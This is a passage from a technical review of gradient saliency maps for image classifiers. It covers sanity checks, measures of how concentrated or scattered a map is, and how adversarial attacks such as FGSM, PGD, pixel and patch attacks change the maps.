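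Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the fine detail out of the gradient. The filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image nearly as well as the original, and better than a shuffled gradient or one set to zero. They also measured "faithfulness", a score that is higher when adding the map's brightest pixels to a blank image raises the class probability quickly and removing them from the photograph lowers it quickly. Filtering raised the plain map's score from 0.18 to 0.28. However, they had chosen the amount of filtering to maximise this score, although on different images, and a second measure barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still accepts the pooling explanation and includes the filter in its own comparison.

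Filtering helped less on a vision transformer, which suggests another source of grain. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, describe each transformer layer as a linear operation $L(X)$ that itself depends on the input $X$. In an attention layer, for example, the mixing proportions change with the image. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts:

$$D_XF = L(X) + \big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

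The first part keeps the proportions fixed. The second measures how the proportions would change, and it can be large and unstable even when the first is steady. Cutting the image into patches also leaves a grid pattern in the map.

### Do the bright pixels matter to the network?

A saliency map could look sensible and still reveal little about the network. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They proposed two checks, each of which should change a useful map. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

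Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed the checks because its maps stayed almost the same even with random weights. Gradient × input was harder to judge by eye, because multiplying the gradient by the photograph kept a bird's outline visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the checks depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. The plain gradient passed either way, so its map depends on what the network has learned. In the two-object images, that map was also bright only on the object that determined the label.

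A more demanding test gave a worse result. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) ranked the input values of every image by gradient size. It made one copy of the dataset that kept only the top $k$% of values and another that kept only the bottom $k$%, with the rest set to zero. It then trained a new network on each copy and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means the values with the largest gradients carry more information about the class than those with the smallest. Random rankings give a difference of zero on average.

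For simple fully connected networks, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers but close to zero on small pictures of clothing. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the darkest values were more useful than the brightest. (Adversarially trained networks did much better.)

One objection is that a retrained network learns from whatever the masked images still contain, which may not be what the original network used. Shah and colleagues got similar but less consistent results without retraining. They also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative part of each image is known. Every image has one block above another. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless pattern. The digit is at the top in half the images and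 at the bottom in the rest.

Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the meaningless block left almost every prediction unchanged, but the networks' gradient maps were bright on both blocks. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the maps were bright only on the digit. They use the term feature leakage for gradients that mark places where the evidence appears in other images as well as where it appears in this one. This makes sense because the gradient measures sensitivity, and a network that detects digits in either block will respond if someone starts drawing one in the block without a digit.

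They also proved a version of this for a simplified dataset and an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In their example with ten input values, the signal can appear only in the first five. The gradient is equally large on those five and zero on the rest, so the value that contains the signal gets only a fifth of the map's total. A real network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

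Newer benchmarks have not settled how well bright pixels match what a network uses. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 kinds of heatmap on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of their measures tests how closely the change in output from altering random sets of pixels matches the brightness of those pixels in the heatmap. Every average was between −0.072 and 0.085, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the measure could not separate good methods from bad ones. They used only 20 random sets per image instead of the usual 100, so the measure might work better with more sets.

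### How concentrated a clean map is

The table gives more informative results from the same benchmark, on where the brightness falls in plain gradient maps of the predicted class. The photographs come with exact outlines of the objects, which cover 18% of the image on average. The target ratio is the share of a map's total value inside the outline. The next column shows how often the brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. Sparseness measures how unevenly the values are distributed, from 0 for a perfectly even map to nearly 1 for a single bright pixel.

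| Network | Target ratio | Brightest pixel in box | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-v2 (part convolutional, part transformer) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (transformer with simplified attention) | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (larger version) | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| PVT-v2-B2 (transformer) | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
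| Swin-B (transformer) | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| MaxViT-S (transformer) | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Chance level | 0.18 | 0.61 | |

On ResNet-50, a typical pixel on the object is about 3.6 times as bright as one in the background, but the background is so much larger that it still holds 56% of the total brightness. On ViT-B/16, the object's pixels are only about twice as bright, and the background holds 70% of the total. The focus on core subjects that Yap and colleagues describe in clean maps is therefore a tendency, and a fairly weak one for many transformers. The networks also differ in size, so the gap may not be entirely due to their design.

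The brightest pixel is a poor guide because the boxes are large and usually central, so a random pixel lands inside one about 61% of the time. Four of the transformers score close to that. Central objects could also inflate the target ratio, since a map that was always bright in the middle would beat 18% regardless of the photograph. Feature leakage would produce this bias, because the gradient would mark the places where subjects usually appear.

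A map with a low target ratio may still be accurate. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a network may really use the object's surroundings, and an accurate map would then be bright there. But some of the brightness outside the object may have another cause. Wróbel and colleagues found that gradient × input puts 55% to 70% of its total inside the object's box on four vision transformers. Their own method, which removes the unstable part of the gradient and averages over small rotations and noise, puts 79% to 83% there. They give no chance level, and a box contains a lot of background, so these figures are not comparable with the target ratios in the table.

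A concentrated map is not necessarily concentrated on the object. In the table, the four networks with the sparsest maps also have the four lowest target ratios. ResNet-50's sparseness of 0.46 is only slightly above the 0.41 that the absolute values of pure Gaussian noise would score. SmoothGrad lowers ResNet-50's sparseness to 0.34 and barely changes its target ratio, from 0.44 to 0.46. The smoothed map looks cleaner because neighbouring pixels have more similar values, even though its brightness is spread more evenly.

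Clean maps are also easy to disturb. Nishankar and colleagues scored how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, with lower scores for steadier maps. The plain gradient scored 0.77 on ResNet-50 and 2.69 on ViT-B/16, while SmoothGrad scored 0.24 and 0.70. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, adds that noise in a convolutional network's input can move the bright areas to new positions. A change in the map after an attack is therefore weak evidence of an effect specific to attacks, unless random noise of the same size changes the map less.

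## Measuring how concentrated or scattered a map is

A saliency map can lose its focus on the subject by becoming diffuse (brightness spread evenly over the image), scattered (many separate bright spots) or displaced (still concentrated, but in the wrong place). No single measure can show which has happened. Yap and colleagues caption their attacked maps as having "more scattered regions", but they report entropy, which does not distinguish many small spots from one large patch of the same total area.

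Most measures of spread start by dividing each pixel's value $M_i$ by the total of the map:

$$p_i = \frac{M_i}{\sum_j M_j}$$

The result $p_i$ is the pixel's share of the brightness, and the shares of all $N$ pixels add up to one.

### Four maps of sixteen pixels

Take a 4 × 4 image whose object fills the four central pixels. Here are a focused map and one example of each problem:

$$
\underbrace{\begin{matrix}0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{matrix}}_{\text{focused}}
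\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{matrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{matrix}}_{\text{displaced}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{matrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\end{matrix}}_{\text{scattered}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{matrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{matrix}}_{\text{diffuse}}
$$

The table gives their scores, and the definitions follow it.

| Measure | Focused | Displaced | Scattered | Diffuse |
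|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram entropy (bits) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Spatial entropy (bits) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Effective pixel count | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Gini index | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target ratio | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Centroid's distance from object | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial variance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Connected bright regions | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

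The first five measures give the focused, displaced and scattered maps identical scores because they depend only on the maps' values, not on where those values occur. The last four take position into account, but only the target ratio distinguishes all three maps, and it cannot distinguish the displaced map from the diffuse one.

### Two kinds of entropy

Histogram entropy sorts the pixels into brightness levels and measures how evenly they fill the levels. If $q_v$ is the fraction of pixels at level $v$, then

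$$H_{\text{hist}} = -\sum_{v} q_v \log_2 q_v$$

The entropy of a histogram with $L$ levels is at most $\log_2 L$, which is 8 bits for 256 levels. *Reflections on Shannon Information* (2016) describes this definition of entropy as "totally blind to any spatial structure". An image of random noise and a smooth ramp from black to white have the same entropy if every level appears equally often in both.

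Histogram entropy is also an unreliable measure of how evenly saliency is spread. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) reports that low entropy of the saliency levels goes with highly concentrated maps. This holds when most of the map is equally dark, because most pixels then have the same level. But every pixel in the diffuse map above also has the same level, so its entropy is 0, lower than that of the focused map.

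Spatial entropy uses the shares of brightness instead:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy $H$ of a map runs from 0, when one pixel has all the brightness, to $\log_2 N$, when all $N$ pixels have the same value. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, call this quantity "complexity" and use natural logarithms, so dividing their values by 0.693 converts them to bits. The effective pixel count, $2^H$, is easier to picture. If four pixels are equally bright and the rest are zero, the entropy is 2 bits and the effective count is 4, wherever those four pixels are. An increase of 0.1 bits raises the effective count by about 7%.

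The spatial entropy of a 224 × 224 map is at most $\log_2 50{,}176$, or about 15.61 bits. Yap and colleagues define their entropy through "the probability of pixels of value i", which is the wording of a histogram entropy, but they report an average of 15.27 bits for clean images, nearly twice the 8-bit maximum for a 256-level histogram. They may have calculated the spatial entropy, or they may have counted every distinct decimal value as its own level. In the second case, any map in which no two pixels tie would score 15.61 bits however concentrated it was, so the score would be almost useless as a measure of spread.

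If 15.27 is a spatial entropy and the maps were 224 × 224, the effective pixel count is about 39,500, or 79% of the image. A map that is bright only on its subject is unlikely to have a count that high. The entropy is even slightly higher than that of the absolute values of Gaussian noise, which is about 15.2 bits on a grid of this size.

Real maps tend to have entropy near the maximum because the many dim background pixels together contribute a lot. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) divided the entropy by its maximum, $\log N$, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Their maps, which show how much covering each part of a picture weakens its match with a brain scan, scored close to 1 for every network they compared. On a 224 × 224 map, a score of 0.98 is equivalent to an even spread over only about 80% of the pixels. They found differences between networks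 only after shrinking the maps by keeping the largest value in each neighbourhood, and recalculating the entropy at several sizes. Unlike entropy at a single scale, this procedure depends on which bright pixels are neighbours.

### The Gini index and the interquartile range

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the values from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest share and $p_{(N)}$ the largest. Then

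$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{(k)}\,\frac{N-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

The sparseness scores given earlier for clean maps are of this kind, so a higher score means a more concentrated map, the reverse of entropy. A map with a single bright pixel scores $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.94 for sixteen pixels and nearly 1 for a full-sized map.

The Gini index is the only one of the fifteen measures in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) that meets all six of the paper's criteria. One criterion, cloning, matters for comparing maps of different sizes. If software enlarges a map from 224 × 224 to 448 × 448 by turning each pixel into four identical ones, the Gini index stays the same and the spatial entropy rises by 2 bits. Hurley and Rickard also assume that reordering the values should not change the result. That is reasonable for a list of numbers, but rearranging the pixels of an image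 changes the picture.

A map can correctly have a low Gini index when the relevant features cover most of the image. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of an aerial scene covered in forest. A map that correctly marked most of the scene had a sparseness of 0.08, while another method's map scored 0.47. Image content can also raise the index. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, point out that images of handwritten digits are mostly black, so even an ordinary network's maps can score high. They therefore compare networks by the difference in Gini index on the same images.

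The interquartile range is the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the values:

$$\text{IQR} = Q(0.75) - Q(0.25)$$

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies the interquartile range to signed attributions, which measure how far the predicted class's probability drops when each input number is set to zero. The paper also tests the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. It describes a large value of any of these as "dispersion", meaning that the attribution values differ from one another, not that the bright pixels lie far apart. In a saliency map with a fixed total, widely differing values make the map less even. The perfectly diffuse map above has an interquartile range of zero.

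The other three maps do too, if we take the twelfth of the sixteen sorted values as the 75th percentile. Only a quarter of their pixels are bright, and changes within the top quarter don't affect the interquartile range. An object that covers 18% of a photograph, the average in the benchmark of clean maps, could become ten times brighter in the map without changing the interquartile range.

### Where the brightness lies

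Measures of position need to know where the object is. If $\Omega$ is the set of pixels inside its outline, the target ratio is

$$T = \sum_{i \in \Omega} p_i$$

A map with equal brightness everywhere has a ratio equal to the fraction of the image that the object covers. This is the chance level in the earlier table of clean maps. A fall in the ratio shows that brightness left the object but not where it went. The diffuse and displaced maps, for example, both score 0.25. If a photograph contains two objects, adding up the shares inside the second shows whether it gained the brightness that the first lost. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) uses this method to distinguish a shift between objects from a shift to the background.

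The centroid is the map's centre of mass. With $r_i$ for the row and column of pixel $i$, and $c_\Omega$ for the centre of the object, the centroid $\mu$ and its distance from the object are

$$\mu = \sum_i p_i r_i, \qquad D = \lVert \mu - c_\Omega \rVert$$

The centroid distance detects the displaced map, but it is zero for the scattered one because the four corners balance around the centre, even though none of the brightness is on the object. This is a practical problem because photographs often have central subjects. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, found a version of it in networks that control simulated robots. On the single video frame they examined, attacks lowered the average target ratio for all four networks but moved the centroid closer to the target for two of them. They recommend reading target ratio, centroid distance and entropy together.

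Spatial variance measures how far the brightness lies from its own centroid:

$$V = \sum_i p_i \lVert r_i - \mu \rVert^2$$

In the focused map, every bright pixel is half a pixel from the centroid in each direction, so $V = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. In the scattered map, each is one and a half pixels away in each direction, so $V = 4.5$. Spatial variance therefore distinguishes the focused map from the scattered one, while entropy and the Gini index cannot. It needs no outline of the object, but without one it cannot detect displacement. It also does not measure evenness, because the diffuse map is more even than the scattered one but scores lower, at 2.5. On real maps, the square root of $V$ is easier to interpret because it is a distance in pixels. For an even 224 × 224 map, it is about 91.

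### Counting the bright regions

None of these measures gives the number of spots. Two tight spots at opposite edges of an image can have the same spatial variance as fifty spread between them. To count spots, we choose a threshold $t$, keep the pixels with at least a fraction $t$ of the largest value, join those that touch along a side or at a corner, and count the connected regions. The scattered map has four regions, and the others have one each.

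The count depends heavily on $t$. Two bright spots joined by a bridge at 40% brightness form one region at a threshold of 0.3 and two at 0.5. On a grainy gradient map, small changes in the threshold can create or merge many regions at once. *SpaNN* (2025), on detecting adversarial patches, calls a detector with one fixed threshold "brittle" and uses a range of thresholds instead. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) average over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 when they compare maps with object outlines.

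A plain count also treats a stray speck as equal to a whole dog. Weighting the regions fixes this. If $P_j$ is region $j$'s share of the brightness that survives the threshold, the entropy over regions is

$$H_{\text{reg}} = -\sum_j P_j \log_2 P_j$$

A single region scores 0, four equal regions score 2 bits, and a faint speck adds very little. *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (2022) and *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) both call a measure of this type "spatial entropy", which is confusing because the pixel-by-pixel measure has the same name. With a threshold of half the maximum, the diffuse map is one big region and scores 0, but its pixel-by-pixel entropy is the highest possible.

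### How processing changes the scores

Multiplying a whole map by a constant doesn't change its shares $p_i$, so measures built on shares don't change either. The interquartile range grows in proportion to the constant, so a network with larger gradients gets a larger score even when its map has the same pattern. Myana and colleagues' measure of grain also depends on scale. It applies a small filter to the map to detect abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, estimates a noise variance $\sigma^2$ from the result, and reports $-\log_{10}\sigma^2$. Dividing the map by ten raises this score by 2 without making the map any less grainy.

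Adding a constant changes the shares. An extra 0.1 in every pixel of the focused map raises the spatial entropy from 2 to 3.09 bits and the effective pixel count from 4 to 8.5, and lowers the Gini index from 0.75 to 0.54. A faint background can therefore affect these measures more than the bright pixels do. Many display routines subtract the smallest value before dividing by the largest, which would undo this change and bring the entropy back to 2 bits. So a displayed heatmap can have much lower entropy than the gradient map it was made from.

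Clipping the brightest values makes a map more even. In a 4 × 4 version of the earlier example, with one pixel at 10 and the rest at 1, capping the outlier at 2 raises the spatial entropy from 3.32 to 3.97 bits (the maximum is 4) and cuts the Gini index from 0.34 to 0.06. Outliers affect histogram entropy for a different reason. If one pixel is 1,000 times as bright as the others and the range is divided into 256 equal levels, all the other pixels fall in the lowest level and the entropy is nearly zero. Capping that pixel spreads the others over many levels, even though their values haven't changed.

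Smoothing usually raises entropy as well. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two two-pixel maps, each with all its weight on a different pixel. Each map has zero entropy, but their average has the maximum. Blurring a single bright pixel over a 3 × 3 square raises the map's entropy from 0 to 3.17 bits. SmoothGrad's lower sparseness on ResNet-50 fits this pattern. Smoothing can instead lower entropy if the maps are averaged before absolute values are taken, because positive and negative noise then cancels and darkens the background. Blurring also tends to merge neighbouring specks, which lowers the number of regions. A smoothed map can therefore score as more diffuse than the original by entropy but less scattered by number of regions.

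## What attacks do to the map

In 2019 Yap and colleagues measured the scattering they had described. They attacked ImageNet validation photographs with targeted gradient ascent and with FGSM, ran them through SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and averaged the entropy of the saliency maps for each condition. The last two columns of the table give those averages as effective pixel counts, assuming the averages are spatial entropies of 224 × 224 maps.

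| Condition | Average entropy (bits) | Effective pixel count | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 15.27 | 39,500 | 79% |
| Targeted gradient ascent | 15.46 | 45,100 | 90% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 15.50 | 46,300 | 92% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 15.51 | 46,700 | 93% |

The average entropy rises from 15.27 to 15.51 bits, far above the 8-bit limit of the 256-level histogram that the paper's wording suggests. A histogram with a separate level for every distinct value could produce averages this high, but the rise would then show only that fewer pixels had exactly equal values. Spatial entropy is the more charitable reading, and the only one under which the result is about spread.

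On that reading, the clean map is already broad, and the attacks raise its effective pixel count by 14% to 18%. Entropy cannot exceed 15.61 bits, so after FGSM at ε = 0.1 it can rise by only another 0.11 bits. Tripling ε adds 0.01 bits. Stronger attacks may do little more to the map, or the entropy may be too close to its maximum to reflect further scattering.

For comparison, taking the largest absolute value at each pixel across three colour channels of independent Gaussian noise gives a map with a spatial entropy of about 15.47 bits. Maps after targeted gradient ascent have almost exactly the same average entropy, and maps after FGSM have slightly higher averages. By this measure, the attacked maps are as even as maps with no structure.

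The average entropy of the clean maps is low enough to allow for some structure. Grain of this kind lowers the entropy by 0.14 bits from its maximum, and the clean maps are 0.34 bits below the maximum. A subject that covers 18% of the image and is about three times as bright as the background would account for the remaining 0.2 bits. That would fit the pictures in the paper, where the subject stands out on the clean map and the attacked maps are more scattered. But this calculation assumes that the three channels have independent grain. If their gradients tend to be large at the same pixels, the noise score falls towards 15.2 bits. The clean maps are then also about as even as noise, so a bright subject could account for little of their entropy reduction.

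Broad saliency maps are common even without an attack. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes the maps of normally trained networks as noisy and diffuse. Their breadth also depends on training. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 vision transformers of the same small design on ImageNet, for between 30 and 300 passes through the data. Longer training gave sparser saliency, regardless of how the training images were cropped or how strong the weight decay was. An entropy of 15.27 on one copy of SqueezeNet is therefore a poor guide to what is normal for another network.

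The paper is only two pages long and omits several details that affect how much weight the table can bear:

- It gives neither the number of images nor the variation between them, so nobody can tell whether 0.19 bits is large next to the ordinary difference between two photographs.
- It does not give the pixel scale for ε. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 is about 26 of the 255 brightness steps, three times the usual test limit of 8/255 and easy to see. Much ImageNet code first divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225, and on that scale 0.1 is only about 6 steps.
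- It does not name the explained class for the attacked maps. The caption ties the clean map to the true label.

Yap and colleagues explain the rise by pointing out that an attacked image contains many small variations and so takes more bits to encode. But this concerns the entropy of the image. A saliency map is a different array of numbers, and its entropy need not follow the image's.

### Dense perturbations seen through other maps

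Kotyan and Vargas used a different method and also found that a dense attack makes maps more diffuse. They attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, drew the maps with guided backpropagation instead of the plain gradient, and judged them by eye. After the attack, the bright area spread out around its original location rather than moving to another part of the image. This happened in maps for both the true class and the wrong class that the network now predicted.

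Those two results may be less independent than they look. The paper's formulas differentiate the class probability rather than the class score. When two classes share nearly all the probability, raising one lowers the other by almost the same amount, so their plain gradients are almost opposite and their maps are almost identical once the signs are removed. Guided backpropagation partly breaks this symmetry because it discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Diffusion in both maps is still weaker evidence than diffusion in maps of two separate class scores would be.

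Grad-CAM gave a different result for the same images, network and attack. Where the other method had produced a diffuse map, Grad-CAM's bright area for the predicted class stayed in almost the same region after PGD, although the predicted class itself had changed. The map for the true class was strongly distorted on the attacked image, while the map for the wrong class came to resemble the true class's original map. Kotyan and Vargas conclude that PGD leaves the region of interest alone and changes how the network's internal layers interpret it.

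Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks did not visibly change the maps from any existing method they tried. They attacked ImageNet photographs on VGG16, an older convolutional network, with FGSM, its multi-step version and the Carlini-Wagner attack, then drew maps for whichever class the network predicted. They consider the lack of change a flaw in the methods, because a map meant to explain a decision should change when the decision does. It could also be seen as a strength, since the methods still find the object in an attacked image.

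They argue that part of the problem is how the maps are scaled for display. They tested this with guided backpropagation on photographs that contained objects of several classes, comparing the maps for each pair of classes in a photograph. Almost the same pixels were non-zero in both maps, so their outlines were nearly the same. But their average brightness differed by 0 to 80%, and the usual scaling erases that difference.

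Their remedy compares the maps of two classes directly:

1. Compute the map for each class, keeping the colour channels separate.
2. Divide each channel by its own total, so that a single outlier cannot set the scale.
3. Subtract the second class's map from the first.
4. Keep only the positive values.

The difference map keeps only the pixels with a larger share of the first class's map than of the second's. This removes most of what the two maps have in common, much as subtracting the average gradient over all classes does, and it made the effect of attacks visible. On a photograph of a sheepdog, the difference map was bright on the head before the attack and on the background and parts of the body afterwards. When an attack made the network label a vulture as a kite, the bright area moved from the head to the wings.

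Gu and Tresp also looked at failed attacks, which serve as a control. Vulture images that had been through a failed attack still had difference maps that were bright on the head, so the perturbation alone was not enough to move the map in that example. When an attack succeeded, the map was computed for a different class, so the change in the map does not show that the network's sensitivity moved. A map for the kite class may be bright on the wings of an unaltered vulture too.

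A second test gives the difference maps somewhat firmer support. Gu and Tresp took images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack and disturbed the pixels ranked highest in each kind of map. If those pixels cause the error, disturbing them should restore the correct label. Accuracy recovered more with the difference maps than with the others, but it fell again when too many pixels were disturbed, because the object disappeared.

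Dense attacks also change attributions computed without gradients, though the measured change is not a wider map. Yang and colleagues computed attributions for a CIFAR-10 ResNet by setting input numbers to zero. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, they found that the attributions had a larger interquartile range for most attacked images than for an arbitrary clean image. This need not contradict the higher entropy that Yap and colleagues report, because the attributions have no fixed total, so their range can grow without any change in the pattern.

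*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) uses another kind of entropy. It slides a mask across the image and measures the entropy of the class probabilities at each position, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. Images attacked with FGSM had higher entropy than clean ones, though parts of some attacked images had lower entropy. Covering part of an image is therefore more likely to make the prediction uncertain after an attack. This entropy does not measure how many pixels are bright on a gradient map.

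### Less on the target, but not more spread out

The clearest numbers from 2026 come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared four variants of a control agent called Dreamer on a task in which a simulated robot arm reaches for a target. They attacked the 20th frame of one run, a 64 × 64 pixel image, using a ten-step method like PGD at ε = 0.06. They made their maps by occlusion, covering small patches of the frame and recording how far the agent's chosen action changed. Each attacked value in the table is an average over five attacks, each aimed at a different part of the agent's computation.

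| Agent | Target ratio, clean to attacked | Centroid's distance from target (pixels) | Entropy (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 0.030 to 0.018 | 12.2 to 14.1 | 0.980 to 0.981 |
| Dreamer | 0.034 to 0.021 | 15.3 to 14.3 | 0.979 to 0.978 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.035 to 0.025 | 14.6 to 13.4 | 0.982 to 0.987 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.037 to 0.028 | 10.9 to 13.7 | 0.986 to 0.989 |

For all four agents, the target lost between 24% and 40% of its share of the brightness. Entropy barely changed, and for one agent it fell. The entropies in the table must be fractions of the maximum, because the printed formula would allow values up to 8.3 on a frame of this size. The largest rise, for Dreamer-InfoNCE, is about 0.06 bits, roughly a third of the smallest rise that Yap and colleagues report.

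The target ratio can fall sharply while entropy barely changes because the target is tiny. It held only 3% to 4% of the map's brightness before the attack, so losing two fifths of that moves little more than 1% of the total. The clean maps were also nearly even. Each value in an occlusion map depends on a whole patch, which blurs sharp differences.

The five attacks also had different effects. The attack that aimed to shift the agent's internal state took the least brightness off the target but raised entropy the most, making the map more diffuse. The attack that disrupted the agent's internal predictions moved the centroid furthest from the target. The attacks on the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward drew sensitivity away from the target but lowered entropy, leaving the map slightly more concentrated.

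Zhang and colleagues treat all this as supporting evidence, since it comes from a single frame. They used random noise as a control when measuring the agents' performance, but not when comparing maps. The agents also choose actions rather than classes. The result applies to image classifiers only as a warning that displacement and spread do not always occur together.

### Changed pixels and patches

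When a perturbation is localised, a map can be bright on the perturbation itself. Kotyan and Vargas tested this with a pixel attack like that of Su and colleagues. On the attacked images, the map for the predicted class was bright around the changed pixels, whereas under PGD it was spread out.

The new bright spot appeared in the map for the wrong class, while the map for the true class hardly changed. This suggests a real link between the altered pixels and the wrong answer, rather than a side effect of guided backpropagation, though the maps were compared only by eye. Guided backpropagation tends to trace the edges in an image, and one strongly altered pixel creates a new edge, but that edge would show up in the map of every class.

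Grad-CAM gave mixed results here too. The bright area sometimes moved to the changed pixels and sometimes away from them. In some images, the map for one class moved away from the changed pixel while the map for another class concentrated on it.

A saliency map concentrated on a few pixels has lower entropy than an even one. An even map of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 equal pixels and an entropy of 10 bits. If one pixel is a hundred times as bright as the rest, the entropy falls to 9.54 bits and the effective pixel count to about 745. A rule that flags high entropy would therefore miss an image whose map had concentrated on the pixel the attack altered.

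How a patch affects the map depends on the kind of patch. A visible, universal patch has to work on any photograph, so it needs features strong enough to override the rest of the scene. *SentiNet*, which describes a method for detecting such attacks, reports that saliency techniques show these patches as highly salient, contiguous regions. The same techniques also highlight harmless regions that strongly affect the classification, so a bright region alone does not prove that a patch is there.

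Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, made a separate, barely visible patch for each photograph. Their method alters the original pixels while preserving their base colour, and places the patch where the network is vulnerable and people are unlikely to notice it. In a test, 28 participants picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a PGD attack confined to a patch. The patches still made four ImageNet networks classify more than 99% of photographs as "toaster".

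Dutta and Zhang then checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the patch. It lay outside in 53.7% of cases on a ResNet-50 and 81.3% on a large Swin transformer, averaging about 70% across the four networks. They take this as evidence against the common assumption that a patch works by attracting the network's attention. Several defences rely on that assumption.

The patch covers 14% of the image, so a randomly chosen point would lie outside it 86% of the time. The peak lay outside it 70% of the time on average, which means it fell inside about twice as often as chance would predict, and more than three times as often on the ResNet-50. The patch may not have attracted the peak, however, because the method uses the clean image's Grad-CAM map to choose the position, and the patch tends to sit where that map was already bright. Counting how often the clean image's peak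 falls in the same square would separate the two effects. The result does show that a patch attack can succeed on most images while the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map is somewhere else. A defence that inspects only that point would miss most of these patches.

### Attention weights in transformers

Recent work on transformers often examines attention weights instead of gradients. These weights are not derivatives of a class score, so the work does not measure gradient saliency maps, but it shows that attacks can make attention more concentrated or more spread out. *PA-Attack*, a 2026 paper on fooling the image-processing half of vision-language models, compares attention maps by eye. On clean images the maps cover both the subject and its surroundings, while one earlier attack narrows them to a few specific regions. In one example, a plate stays bright but the food on it does not. Jayasundara,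 Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, attacked the weights directly in networks that locate objects, by flattening them, reversing their order, shuffling them among positions, or moving the peak to the least favoured position. Each method made object detection collapse in one widely used network, so a successful attack on that network did not have to flatten the weights. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found that ordinary blur or noise, with no attack on the network, made attention more concentrated in the early layers and more spread out in the later ones.

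### Why the results differ

The studies vary in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| Study | Attack | Map and explained class | Judged by | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yap and colleagues | Targeted ascent, FGSM | Gradient, class not stated | Entropy | Up by 0.19 to 0.24 bits |
| Kotyan and Vargas | PGD | Guided backpropagation, true and wrong class | Eye | More diffuse |
| Kotyan and Vargas | PGD | Grad-CAM, predicted class | Eye | Same region |
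| Kotyan and Vargas | Pixel attack | Guided backpropagation, predicted class | Eye | Moves to the changed pixels |
| Gu and Tresp | FGSM, multi-step FGSM, Carlini-Wagner | Existing methods, predicted class | Eye | None visible |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten-step attacks | Occlusion, agent's action | Target ratio, entropy | Ratio down by 24% to 40%, entropy nearly level |
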